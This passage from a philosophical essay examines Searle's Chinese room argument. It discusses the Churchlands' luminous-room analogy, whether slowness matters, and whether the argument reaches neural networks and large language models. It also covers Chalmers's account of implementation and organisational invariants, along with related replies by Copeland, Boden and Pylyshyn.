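A parody with the same form as an argument, true premises and a false conclusion would show that the argument is invalid. The argument about light has a false premise, so it doesn't show that Searle's derivation is invalid, but it does challenge his support for Axiom 3. In both thought experiments, someone imagines a man doing what a theory says is enough to produce light or meaning, finds that nothing seems to happen, and infers that nothing of the kind could be enough. This reasoning gives the wrong answer about light, so it can't be conclusive about meaning.

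An argument of this form can still have a true conclusion in other cases. Searle points out that nobody can digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion, or run a car on a simulation of burning petrol. One could turn the pizza example into a third argument of the same form: programs are formal, digestion breaks down food, and form by itself is not enough to break down food, so programs are not enough for digestion. All of these premises are true. The form of the argument therefore doesn't show whether meaning is like luminance or like digestion.

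Searle thinks it obvious that a simulation of thinking doesn't think, just as a simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. But burning and digestion are by definition changes in particular kinds of matter, while adding is not, and a computer that simulates an adding machine gives real sums. Searle would say that those sums mean something only to the people who read them. So anyone who compares thinking to digestion or to adding must already have a view about what meaning is.

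The Churchlands agree with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. They therefore reject an apparent implication of the parallel, that the room understands a little Chinese just as the dark room contains a little luminance. They say only that the Chinese room "may appear to be semantically dark", and that this appearance does not entitle Searle to a claim about all symbol manipulation. But Maxwell's critic is wrong because electromagnetic waves are luminous even in the dark room. If the Chinese room has no understanding at all, the two cases differ at the most important point. A computationalist can complete the parallel by claiming that the room does understand. Searle calls the analogy a variant of the reply that the whole room understands, which describes the computationalist's version better than the Churchlands'.

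### Searle's reply

Searle objects that arguments from analogy are "notoriously weak", because one must first establish that the two cases are truly analogous, and he thinks these are not. The explanation of light in terms of electromagnetic radiation is "a causal story right down to the ground", whereas formal symbols, as symbols, have no physical, causal powers except to cause the next step in the program when the machine is running. He also rejects the Churchlands' appeal to future research, because the only relevant properties of 0s and 1s are abstract and already well known.

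Even if this is true of 0s and 1s, people would also need to understand meaning, just as physicists had to learn about light as well as electromagnetism to find out that light is electromagnetic. The Churchlands complain that people have only an uninformed, commonsense understanding of meaning, and complete knowledge of 0s and 1s would not change that. People can also know all the rules of a system without knowing everything that follows from them. For example, the rules of chess are fully known, but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

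Searle's chess argument undermines the parallel more than the point about causal powers does. It implies that the symbols in the Chinese room have no single correct reading, whereas a wave 6 × 10⁻⁷ metres long has that length however anyone interprets it. Maxwell's theory would have been in serious trouble if all the facts about electromagnetic waves had left open whether they were light or sound.

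### Searle's dilemma

Searle then presents the Churchlands with a dilemma about what they mean by "syntax":

- They might mean something abstract and mathematical. Syntax then has no causal powers, so it is not like electromagnetism, and the analogy breaks down.
- They might mean the physics of the machine that runs the program. There is then a real analogy, but it is irrelevant to strong AI, which holds that the physical features of the machine don't matter.

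Searle is right that abstract things have no effects. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, notes that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add 2 and 2. But Maxwell's equations on a blackboard don't light up a room either. The proper counterpart of an electromagnetic wave is a *running* program, and strong AI is a thesis about running programs. Searle grants that when the machine is running, its symbols have the power to cause the next step. A computationalist thinks that thought consists in the right organisation of such steps, so this is the power she needs, and Searle has to show that it is not enough.

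The other half of the dilemma is convincing about a computer's heat and humming. But every machine must have certain physical features to run a given program. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, gives requirements like those Melnyk discussed. The machine must have enough distinct states, and it *would* have to have followed the program if the symbols had been different. These requirements concern what causes what inside the machine, yet machines made of silicon chips and of beer cans can both meet them. This gives the Churchlands a third option, that a program fixes a causal organisation. Syntax in this sense has causal powers without depending on any particular material. Dennett thinks of programming in this way, as changing how an object's move from one state to the next depends on conditions, and he believes such changes could give something a mind. Light has some of the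 same independence, since candles and the Sun both produce it and a physicist can explain what it is without mentioning what either is made of.

The third option avoids the dilemma, but it doesn't show that the organisation is enough for meaning. One of Maudlin's comparisons helps Searle. A valve lifter can be made of many materials, but it must supply enough energy to lift a valve, so a weak photon could never be one. Light also has to meet a physical requirement, because only waves of certain frequencies are visible. A program sets no such requirement, so the organisation it fixes is much less specific than an electromagnetic wave, and a defender of strong AI has to explain how that organisation could still give a thought its particular content.

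### Later uses of the comparison with light

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Crane cited the luminous room in his 1991 book *The Mechanical Mind* but then made a different argument. He thought that if Searle memorised the rules and began to act among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant. Crane acknowledged that this means conceding that thinking cannot be simply symbol manipulation, so his argument does not defend strong AI.

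Paul Churchland used light against Searle again in 1994, when he reviewed *The Rediscovery of the Mind* for the *London Review of Books*. Searle argues in the book that nobody can reduce conscious mental states to the objective features of the brain. Churchland answers that light, too, seems utterly different from electric and magnetic fields oscillating a million billion times a second, even though that is what light is. (The figure is again 10¹⁵, which is strictly the frequency of ultraviolet light.) Churchland thinks the question of reduction depends on whether neuroscientists find brain processes that systematically match all the properties of mental states.

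William Dowling of Rutgers University objected in a letter to the magazine that physics can explain a sunset, but his *consciousness* of the sunset remains to be explained. Churchland had dealt with a similar point in the review. The theory of heat leaves out the effects of heat on consciousness, he says, but it also leaves out the effects of heat on the gross national product of Peru. Both require a further theory, and for consciousness it would be a theory of the brain. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the omission that consciousness is not physical. But nobody had such a theory in 1994, so Churchland could not say that consciousness had already been explained physically, as light had.

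Even if he succeeded, that would not help strong AI. If pains turned out to be brain processes, as light turned out to be electromagnetic waves, it would not follow that a computer running the right program feels pain. Searle could give up his claim that consciousness is irreducible and still keep Conclusion 1.

### Does it matter that the room is slow?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *How the Mind Works* (1997), thought the main lesson of the luminous room was about speed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the Churchlands' story slows the waves down until people no longer see them as light. People who trust their intuitions about the slow waves wrongly conclude that fast waves cannot be light either. Similarly, he says, Searle slows down the mental computations until people no longer think of them as understanding, which is ordinarily much faster.

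The Chinese room could be extremely slow. Dennett cites Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain carries out about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At one operation a second, the man in the room would need about 32 million years to do by hand what a brain does in one second. By coincidence, he is too slow by the same factor as the man with the magnet. A program for Chinese conversation might need far fewer operations than a brain, but the room would probably still be too slow for anyone to think of it as having a conversation.

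Pinker's comparison helps to explain why people are reluctant to say that the *room* understands, but it explains less about the man. If the man holding the magnet could move it 500 trillion times faster, he would see the light. But if the man in the Chinese room worked 10¹⁵ times faster, he would still not know which symbol means "hamburger". So slowness can't be why he doesn't understand Chinese.

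Dennett goes further than Pinker and calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence, meaning speed relative to the surroundings. An intelligent creature could think a hundred times more slowly without any loss if everything that mattered to it also happened a hundred times more slowly. He imagines two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one could guide a body through the real world, and he thinks we may therefore call it a mind and refuse to call the slow one a mind. But this test doesn't clearly exclude the Chinese room, because the room has no body to guide. It only has to answer messages, so it would be fast enough for people who were willing to wait.

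Before the Churchlands and Pinker made their arguments, Maudlin had argued that slowness doesn't rule out consciousness, since slowing down a computer's clock doesn't change the computation. He imagines a machine that completes one cycle every thousand years and spends 999 of those years in pieces, with its parts widely scattered. If running the right program is enough for a conscious experience, then this machine has one, spread over billions of years. Maudlin finds this "exceedingly odd" but sees no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection. He was writing about consciousness rather than understanding, and he rejects computational theories of consciousness for another reason.

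The same reasoning applies to understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that meeting extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages. The Churchlands also report Searle's view that a slow thinker should still be a real thinker.

A defender of strong AI can therefore agree with Pinker that the room's slowness misleads people, but she can't say that the room fails to understand because it is slow. On her theory only the program matters, and the man is running the right one. She has to say that something in the room understands Chinese, which the Churchlands deny.

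## Does the argument reach neural networks?

Axiom 1 covers every neural network that runs as a computer program, including today's large language models. It does not cover a network built directly out of physical parts, but Conclusion 1 is not about such machines either. However, networks make Axiom 3 harder to defend, because their rules do not act on the things that are supposed to have meaning.

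### A network with three layers

Churchland and Churchland describe a simple network of units that loosely resemble neurons. Each input unit has a level of activity and sends a signal of proportional strength to every unit in a middle, or "hidden", layer. Each connection has a weight that strengthens or weakens the signal. The hidden units add up the signals they receive and send signals to an output layer in the same way.

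Suppose a tiny network has two input units with activities 0.5 and 1.0, two hidden units and one output unit.

- The connections to one hidden unit have weights 0.8 and 0.2, so its activity is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.6.
- The connections to the other have weights 0.4 and −0.1, so its activity is 0.5 × 0.4 − 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1.
- The connections to the output unit have weights 0.5 and 2, so its activity is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

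(Practical networks also apply a simple curve to each sum, because otherwise the hidden layer would not expand what the network can compute.) A list of numbers like (0.5, 1.0) is a vector, and the Churchlands call these networks "vector transformers". The weights determine the output for each input. A training procedure can adjust them step by step until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples, so a network can learn a function that nobody knows how to state.

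The Churchlands say that such a network does not manipulate symbols according to "structure-sensitive" rules, which depend on how symbols are arranged, such as the rule that lets a logician go from "P and Q" to "P". A network may learn to follow rules like this, but that is not basically how it works. The Churchlands conclude that the Chinese room does not count against vector transformers, even if it refutes classical AI.

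### Numbers and numerals

Axiom 1 requires only that a program's rules depend on the symbols and not on their meanings, which is less than the Churchlands suppose. Anyone who can multiply and add could do the sums above without knowing whether the network recognises faces or translates Chinese. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) contrasts the explicit rules in the Chinese room with the learned weights of a network, but counts both as rule-based processing. This is correct for Axiom 1, because a rule can work without regard to meaning whether a person wrote it or training produced it.

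Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), has a better reason for doubting that networks are formal. He says a network transforms numbers, not numerals. "7" and "VII" are different numerals for the same number, and a person doing sums on paper handles numerals. A physical unit's activity of 0.6 is a degree of activity, like the depth of water in a bath, and the numeral "0.6" doesn't appear anywhere in the unit.

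Axiom 1 doesn't describe a network whose units are physical components with continuously varying signals, like Mead's artificial retina. But if such a machine thinks because of its physical signals, it doesn't support strong AI. If it thinks because of the function it computes, then a program that computes the same function in the same way should think too, and that program is formal. Almost every network in use, in 1990 and now, is a formal program.

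### Serial and parallel

Searle replies that a serial machine can compute any function a parallel machine can, though it does one operation at a time rather than many at once. People usually ran networks on serial machines anyway. Searle says the man in the room is computationally equivalent to both, so if the man doesn't understand Chinese solely by doing the computations, neither do the machines.

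The equivalence holds in both directions. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) notes that networks can in principle perform any computation that classical symbolic models can. But this is an equivalence of functions, and two processes can compute the same function by different methods. For example, if one child works out 6 × 17 by adding 17 six times and another looks it up in a table, they get the same answer, though only the first child is adding.

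Strong AI holds that the right *program* guarantees a mind, so its claim is about how a machine produces its outputs. Searle and the Churchlands both reject the Turing test partly because it ignores this. So if the man in the Chinese room follows a rule book that merely gives the same answers as a neural network, his failure to understand Chinese is no evidence about whether the network understands it.

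Searle can repair the argument by giving the man a different rule book that tells him to work out each unit's sum, write it down and go on to the next. He then copies the network's method as well as its answers, and only the timing differs.

| System | Same answers as the network? | Works out each unit's sum? | Does a layer's sums at the same time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man with some other rule book | yes | no | no |
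| A man who works through the network unit by unit | yes | yes | no |
| A crowd with one person for each unit | yes | yes | yes |

A defender of strong AI seems to have no reason to care about the timing. The sums within a layer don't depend on one another, so the man gets the same results in any order. The same program can also run on different machines, and doing the sums simultaneously seems to be a feature of the machine. The Churchlands' main argument for parallel processing is that it is fast. That explains why brains need it, but Axiom 1 is not about speed.

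### The Chinese gym

Searle also has a reply to those who think the timing matters. He imagines a gym full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's units and connections. Searle says that the system as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means. Copeland adds that the men might pass each other green tokens for signals that excite a unit and red ones for signals that inhibit it, following lists of how many to hand to whom. During training, they change their lists when a trainer shouts instructions.

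Others had used the idea earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published a story in 1961 in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours. They later learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, and the hero concludes that a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the people of China phoning one another in the pattern in which neurons fire. The students act as an ordinary digital computer and the callers act as a brain, yet many readers find it equally absurd that either crowd should have a mind. This suggests that they are reacting to the crowd rather than to the kind of computation it performs.

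The Churchlands answer that it is irrelevant whether any person in the gym understands Chinese, because "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does." The philosopher David Cole had made a similar point in 1984 by imagining that his neurons were conscious and wrongly found it implausible that their joint activity produced someone who understood English. Like Copeland's reply about the original room, these replies block the inference that the whole doesn't understand because no member does, but they don't show that the whole understands anything. Searle's remark that the *system* has no way to learn the meanings doesn't rely on that inference, but it assumes Axiom 3.

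The Churchlands also object that the gym is far too small. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections in total. With one person for each neuron and a child running back and forth for each connection, the simulation needs over 100 trillion people. That is nearly 19,000 times the world's 1990 population of about 5.3 billion, though the Churchlands say only "over 10,000" earths. If someone did build such a system with all the brain's pathways faithfully copied, the Churchlands think the default assumption should be that it would think, though they don't claim to know that it would.

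The numbers are a good reason to distrust what people imagine about the gym. Searle grants that mental features might emerge from the size and complexity of a huge system, but replies that this has nothing to do with computation. The man who works alone carries out the same computation as the 100 trillion people. If the crowd understands Chinese and the man's work produces no understanding, something other than the computation makes the difference. The Churchlands can accept that because they aren't defending strong AI, but a computationalist has to reject it and say that the man's work also produces understanding of Chinese, though not in him.

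### From the simulation to the network

Copeland finds a further gap in the gym argument. Even if the whole gym understands nothing, Searle still has to show that the network it simulates understands nothing. The inference would be that the network can't understand Chinese because a simulation of it can't. One of Searle's favourite examples shows that this kind of inference fails, since a simulated storm leaves everyone dry but a real one doesn't. The inference would also imply that Chinese speakers don't understand Chinese, which Searle denies, because a large enough crowd could simulate a Chinese speaker's brain.

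Searle's more careful conclusion, that the network doesn't understand Chinese *solely by virtue of* its computations, survives this. It does follow if the gym performs the same computations without understanding. Copeland replies that the gym would have to perform exactly the same computations. Someone who thinks the mind is a computational process has to accept that an exact simulation of it would have a mind, because an exact simulation of a computational process is that process. She doesn't have to accept this about every rough imitation. Copeland thinks nobody could get men with pockets full of tokens to exactly simulate a network that might have 10¹⁵ connections, and he has no firm intuitions about a world in which they could.

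This is fair as a warning about intuitions, but Searle needs only a possible case, since strong AI is a claim about anything that runs the right program. Much of Copeland's objection also doesn't apply to the man working alone. If a network is a program on a digital computer, he can reproduce its calculations digit for digit, given enough paper and a far longer life than anyone has.

### Chalmers on subsymbolic computation

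*Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers, 1992) argues that Searle's argument does apply to neural networks. Chalmers attributes the opposing view to an ambiguity in the word "symbol", which can mean a *computational token* (anything that a system's rules act on) or a *representation* (something that stands for something else). Searle's argument is about systems that manipulate tokens, and networks do this because they are computational systems.

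Chalmers thinks networks differ from classical programs in how tokens relate to representations. Classical AI programmers often used LISP, where a basic symbol, or "atom", might be ELEPHANT. The rules act on this atom, which is also supposed to represent elephants. In the networks Chalmers has in mind, the rules act on single units and connections, but no single unit represents anything. Instead, a pattern of activity across many units represents elephants. Chalmers calls computation *subsymbolic* when the tokens lie below the level of the representations in this way.

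This test does not depend on the hardware. A network with one unit for each concept counts as symbolic, and a serial computer can run a subsymbolic program. One might object that ELEPHANT is also a pattern, since the computer stores it as a row of bits. Chalmers answers that the computer always moves those bits as one chunk, and that any other row would work as well. A programmer can rename ELEPHANT as APPLE throughout, and the program will run as before. But if someone swapped a network's pattern for elephants with its pattern for dogs, the network would stop working properly, and adjusting the weights to compensate would disturb its other representations.

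Chalmers then argues that Axiom 3 is false as it stands. He takes it to mean that no system that only follows rules can have content. A brain follows the laws of physics, and its neurons fire without regard to meaning, yet it has content. He suggests a more modest axiom, that syntax at one level is never enough for semantics *at that same level*. This axiom applies to the man in the Chinese room, because the characters he shuffles are themselves supposed to have meaning, but it doesn't count against networks.

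The example of the brain does not refute Searle, because obeying a law of physics is not following a formal rule in his sense. A 0 can be anything that the machine can tell from a 1, but nothing could replace an electric charge while the same laws went on applying. Chalmers's main point doesn't depend on the brain, however. The evidence for Axiom 3 consists of cases like Russian grammar, logical formulas and Chinese characters, where people rearrange the same things whose meaning is in question. Someone can be sure about these cases and still be unsure about a system whose rules act on something smaller than the things that might have meaning.

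The chess argument is a more serious difficulty for Chalmers. His exchange of patterns shows that each pattern has its own role in the network, but a pattern can have its own role without being about elephants. Putnam's permutation leaves the patterns in place and changes what they stand for, so it works on patterns as well as on atoms. Patterns do restrict the possible readings more than arbitrary labels do. If the patterns for elephants and dogs resemble each other more than either resembles the pattern for apples, a natural reading has to preserve that similarity, but several readings could do so. Chalmers admits that it is a mystery how meaning could emerge from syntax at a lower level, but says it is equally a mystery how meaning emerges from the mechanics of a brain.

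### Clark's finer grain

The philosopher Andy Clark made a related proposal in his book *Microcognition*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but blamed the program's coarse structure. Functionalists usually describe the mind in large pieces, such as a belief that leads to an action. Clark thinks they should describe it at the level of a neural network, a view he calls *microfunctionalism*. It allows that a system might copy the mind's large-scale organisation and have no experiences, while one that copied the fine detail would have them.

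Course notes from Rutgers University quote a passage in which Clark imagines specifying the mind as a web of mathematical relations between simple processing units. Once we do this, he says, "intuitions begin to shift." They may, but this is only a reason to trust the Chinese room less. Clark says his specification is still formal. Strong AI leaves open which program is the right one, so his proposal is a version of strong AI with a very detailed program. Axiom 1 applies to it, and if Axiom 3 is true of all programs, Clark's microfunctionalism is false.

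### Large language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text, typically to predict what comes next. It is formal in the sense of Axiom 1 because it runs on digital chips that multiply and add stored numbers without regard to meaning. Recent writers who say that these models are not symbolic usually use the word in a narrower sense.

*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) lists four ways the models are "Nonclassical". They encode information as values on continuous scales, and they compress statistical patterns in language instead of storing its syntax explicitly. They process information with nondigital operations such as matrix multiplication, and they learn by association rather than by testing explicit hypotheses. Even if all four claims are true, they don't affect Axiom 1. Matrix multiplication is the arithmetic of the three-layer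 network on a larger scale. The values are continuous in the mathematical description, but a chip stores each one as a finite string of bits, which the man in the room could copy out.

Whether the models are subsymbolic in Chalmers's sense is less clear. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports that modern networks show signs of symbol processing, such as the ability to produce new combinations. It places the underlying subsymbolic processes at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, the procedure by which a system solves a problem. On this account, a network can compute the same function as a symbolic program by a different method, and Searle's point about serial machines leaves out this difference in method.

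Chalmers complicated the question by adding that a system is not truly subsymbolic if it can be redescribed as a symbolic system at a higher level, because the lower level is then only a detail of how the symbols are stored. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced the whole process that produces a network's internal vectors with a single equation that builds a symbolic structure, and the network's behaviour remained largely the same. This worked for small networks trained to manipulate lists, and for large language models on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

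One of these researchers, Paul Smolensky, proposed the 1988 hypothesis on which Chalmers based his condition. The hypothesis rules out only a complete and precise description at the level of concepts, so a close approximation doesn't contradict it. The equation also replaces only the part of the network that produces the vectors, and the rest still has to process them. But the closer such approximations get, the less a defender of language models can rely on Chalmers's distinction to argue that Searle's argument doesn't apply to these models.

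## Does it matter that a program has to be running?

It matters because it changes what Axiom 3 has to mean. Strong AI is about physical systems that run programs, and in a running program one state causes the next. So to refute strong AI, Searle has to show that no pattern of causes is enough for content, which is harder than showing that no arrangement of symbols is enough.

### Programs on paper and programs at work

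Searle defines strong AI as the view that anything that *implements* the right program has a mind, but Axiom 1 and Conclusion 1 are about programs themselves. As Dennett pointed out, a program on a shelf does nothing. If "program" means a set of rules throughout the derivation, Conclusion 1 is true, but defenders of strong AI can accept it because they never thought that a set of rules had a mind.

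Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, says that Searle's argument "equivocates between programs and implementations". He grants that programs are syntactic. But an implementation is a running computer, a physical system whose circuits and voltages affect one another much as neurons do, and he thinks it can have content because of this. He writes, "Syntax may not be sufficient for semantics, but the right kind of causation is."

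According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers made the same point in 1996 with a parody:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The premises are true and the conclusion is false, because people make cakes by following recipes. The written recipe isn't crumbly, but anyone who follows it uses flour, butter and an oven, which make the cake crumbly.

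The parody exposes a missing step in Searle's wording, but recipes, unlike programs, name their ingredients, so everyone who follows one uses things with the right physical properties. A recipe more like a program would read, "Take some A, rub in half as much B, and apply C until firm." Someone could follow it with sand, glue and a hairdryer, so the parody's conclusion, that following the recipe is not sufficient for making a cake, is true in this case.

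Running a program can guarantee that a machine has a property the program itself lacks, even if the program doesn't specify what the machine is made of. The lines of a program for sorting names need not be in alphabetical order, but any machine that finishes running it will have put the names in that order. Searle would expect this, since alphabetical order is only an arrangement of symbols. Whether running a program could also guarantee semantic content depends on what else all the machines that run it must have in common.

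### What running a program requires

On Chalmers's account, a physical system implements a computation when the causal structure of the system mirrors the formal structure of the computation. He explains this first for a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and a table of rules. For each state and input, the table gives the next state and the output. One can check whether a physical system implements the automaton as follows:

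1. Sort the system's physical states into groups, and match each group with one of the automaton's internal states. Match the system's inputs and outputs with the automaton's in a similar way.
2. For each row of the table, ask whether being in a matching state and receiving a matching input would reliably cause the system to enter the right next state and produce the right output.
3. The system implements the automaton if it passes on every row, including rows that never come up.

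For example, a machine might have two states, A and B, and take one step every second. Its inputs and outputs are each 0 or 1. A push-button lamp implements this machine, and so does a man who turns a coin over whenever he hears a bell.

| Rule | Push-button lamp | Man with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| In A with input 0, stay in A and output 0 | Off, and nobody presses: it stays dark | Tails, and no bell: he leaves the coin and says "tails" |
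| In A with input 1, go to B and output 1 | Off, and someone presses: it lights up | Tails, and the bell rings: he turns the coin and says "heads" |
| In B with input 0, stay in B and output 1 | On, and nobody presses: it stays lit | Heads, and no bell: he leaves the coin and says "heads" |
| In B with input 1, go to A and output 0 | On, and someone presses: it goes dark | Heads, and the bell rings: he turns the coin and says "tails" |

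Suppose a lamp's button is not connected to anything, and a timer turns the lamp on at eight and off at ten. One evening, somebody happens to press the button at exactly eight and exactly ten. Everything that happens fits the table, but the lamp isn't implementing the automaton, because a press at nine would not have turned it off. Chalmers requires the rules to hold for what *would* have happened as well as for what did. He uses this requirement against Putnam's claim that ordinary objects implement every finite-state automaton. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) examines that claim at greater length.

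A program for conversation needs a more detailed account, because its states have parts. Chalmers describes the machine's overall state as a list of smaller states, such as the contents of each square on a Turing machine's tape. Each item on the list should match a separate part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the program's rules require.

Chalmers deliberately leaves meaning out of this account, because he thinks content is too poorly understood to help define computation. He also points out that a machine can run randomly chosen rules that have no sensible interpretation. In *A Theory of Computational Implementation* (2016), Rescorla proposes instead that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. The system must reliably move between computational states as the model's instructions require. If a model described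 some states as representing numbers, only a system whose states represented numbers would implement it, so implementing it would guarantee content. But that would not help strong AI, because such a model is not a program in Searle's sense.

Chalmers's account is close to the one that Melnyk thought Searle assumed. Melnyk called running a program in this sense purely formal and Chalmers calls it causal, and both are right. Running a program requires a particular pattern of causes, which makes it causal, but the materials and meanings involved make no difference, which makes it formal.

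Searle can therefore keep the step of the proof that treats running a program as a formal property. But "formal" must then cover patterns of causes, and Axiom 3 must mean that no such pattern, however complicated, guarantees content. The definition of "symbol" does not establish this, and neither do examples from Russian grammar and elementary logic, which are about how people arrange marks. The Chinese room is more relevant, because the man carries out the steps and would have handed back different symbols if he had received different ones. So the objection weakens Searle's claim that the axiom is true by definition more than it weakens the Chinese room thought experiment.

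### What the hardware can contribute

Searle can reply, as in the second half of his dilemma for the Churchlands, that the hardware's powers are irrelevant to strong AI. This reply works well for powers that only some machines have. The lamp warms the room slightly and the coin does not, although both run the same program. So the program doesn't guarantee warmth, and it wouldn't guarantee a mind either if minds required electricity.

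The same reasoning excludes speed, which makes no difference to which program is running, as with the slowness of the Chinese room. Speed may still matter in research on cognition, where Miłkowski (2011) argues that features of an implementation beyond its abstract properties, such as its timing, are crucial. That is plausible, since a brain that took an hour to recognise a tiger would be a poor guide to how people do so.

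However, defenders of strong AI can appeal to whatever all machines running the program have in common. The lamp and the coin both switch when prompted, and would have done so if prompted earlier. Searle overlooked this possibility in his 2010 argument about the phrase "same implemented program".

As Searle said, the phrase leaves out the brain's biology. But it includes causation, because it applies to a group of systems only if their states cause one another in the required pattern. Searle still has to show that brains have content because of their biology rather than because of such a pattern.

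Chalmers argues that if brains have content because of their causal organisation and causal relations, then running programs can have it in the same way. He finds the premise about brains extremely plausible. Searle rejects it because he thinks the brain's particular biochemistry enables it to cause mental states. Pointing out that a program has to be running is not enough to establish either view of brains.

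### Instructions that do something

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued in 1988 that Searle was wrong to think of programs as pure syntax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she said that a program's "procedural consequences", meaning what it makes a machine do, give it a "toehold in semantics". She meant a causal kind of semantics, not denotation, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for.

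An onlooker can read the Chinese symbols in Searle's room as chess moves, and nothing in the room rules out that reading. But she can't as easily read a Turing machine's code for "move left" as "move right", because the machine moves left when it reaches that code. In 2002 the philosopher John Haugeland made the related claim that we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we understand its processor as responding to the instructions as meaningful.

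This answers part of the chess argument, but only for instructions. The Chinese word for "hamburger" isn't an instruction to the machine. Inside the room, it affects only other symbols, and none of those effects involves a hamburger.

Even an instruction can cause something without meaning it. Pushing down a toaster's lever makes the wires heat up, but the lever doesn't mean "heat up". The encyclopedia notes that some characters programmers use are just switches that make a machine do something, such as turn a dot on the screen red.

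One difference between an instruction and a switch is that a machine can fail to carry out an instruction. Suppose a fault makes Turing's machine move right whenever it reaches the code for "move left". We would say the machine was getting the instruction wrong. But if the code means whatever it causes, it now means "move right", and the machine is working correctly. We can call this a fault because we know what the designer intended, so Searle would say the meaning is derived from the designer. Boden's toehold is not enough for a mind unless someone can explain how a machine's own states could determine what counts as a mistake.

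### Simulation and duplication

Searle meant his pizza example to show that simulating a process does not duplicate it. He also points out that nobody expects to get wet in a pool of Ping-Pong balls that represent water molecules. A model includes only some features of a thing, and Searle thinks AI researchers forget this when the thing is a mind. He says he could easily program his computer to print "I love you, Suzy" without the computer being in love.

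Chalmers accepts these examples and gives a general test for when a simulation is also the real thing. He uses "causal topology" for the pattern of interactions among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of. A property is an *organisational invariant* if a system keeps it through every change that preserves this pattern, such as moving or stretching the system, swapping a mechanical link for an electrical one, or replacing small parts with others that do the same job.

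Most properties fail this test:

- An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it isn't flying.
- If engineers gradually replaced the parts involved in digestion with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, eventually no food would break down.
- A tube of toothpaste stops being one if someone replaces the toothpaste with peanut butter.

Keeping track of whether a button has been pressed an odd or even number of times is an organisational invariant. The lamp does it with electricity and the man does it with a coin, provided that both start in state A. A suitable computer simulation has the same causal topology as the thing it simulates, so it duplicates the organisational invariants and only simulates everything else. A simulated hurricane isn't a hurricane because hurricanes essentially involve wind and air.

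The test explains why Searle is right about pizza without assuming that minds are like pizza. It also weakens his charge that believers in strong AI are really dualists who think the mind is formal and abstract, with no essential connection to anything physical. An organisational invariant doesn't depend on any particular material, but it does need a physical system whose parts affect one another, so the lamp and the coin are not evidence for dualism.

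Some properties depend on more than organisation but do not depend on biology. One question in the encyclopedia is whether an artificial heart is a simulation of a heart or a duplicate made from different materials. For the patient it is a duplicate, because it pumps real blood. But a computer program that simulates a heart pumps nothing, even if it reproduces the causal pattern perfectly. If minds are like hearts, people might build a mind out of silicon, but running the right program would not guarantee a mind.

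### Does content depend only on organisation?

Chalmers argues in two ways that most mental properties are organisational invariants. For states such as belief, learning and perception, he relies on the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who held that something is a belief because of its causal role. If so, any system with the same causal organisation has the same beliefs, as long as it is related to its surroundings in the right way. This argument assumes functionalism, so it gives Searle no reason to change his mind.

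For conscious experience, which he thinks causal roles probably cannot define, Chalmers offers a thought experiment that he calls "dancing qualia". (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.)

1. Suppose that two systems have the same causal topology but different experiences, because one consists of neurons and the other of silicon chips.
2. Turn the first system into the second by replacing a few neurons at a time with chips that do the same job. Somewhere along the way there must be two systems that have different experiences, although less than a tenth of the parts are different.
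3. Take the first of these two systems, install the chips from the second beside the neurons they would replace, and add a switch between them.
4. Flipping the switch should change the person's experience, perhaps from bright red to bright blue.
5. But the causal pattern stays the same, so the person's behaviour and judgements stay the same too. Someone could flip the switch back and forth, and the person would never notice.

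Chalmers thinks step 5 is absurd, so he rejects the supposition in step 1. The argument is strong against anyone who thinks that people always notice large changes in their experience. But he acknowledges that it depends on treating noticing as a matter of causes and effects. Someone who thinks that real noticing requires more than this could hold the strange but consistent view that the person's experience changes while their reports stay the same.

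The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had applied a similar idea to meaning in his 1980 reply to Searle. He imagined surgeons gradually replacing a person's brain cells with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. On Searle's view, he wrote, the person would probably go on speaking in the same way but eventually stop meaning anything by it. This is hard to believe, especially since nobody could say which chip made the difference. But Searle could reply that gradual changes often end in a real difference. If a stomach were replaced bit by bit with metal parts, digestion would eventually stop, even though there is no obvious point at which it would do so.

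Content raises a difficulty that experience does not. Suppose a man who lives alone has a pressure pad in his bedroom doorway that switches a lamp in the hall on and off. If he steps on the pad each time he goes in or out, the lamp is on whenever he is in the bedroom. In a factory, boxes on a conveyor belt press an identical switch, and the lamp is on whenever an odd number of boxes has passed. The two lamps have the same causal organisation, but one carries information about a man and the other about boxes, so their organisation does not settle what they carry information about.

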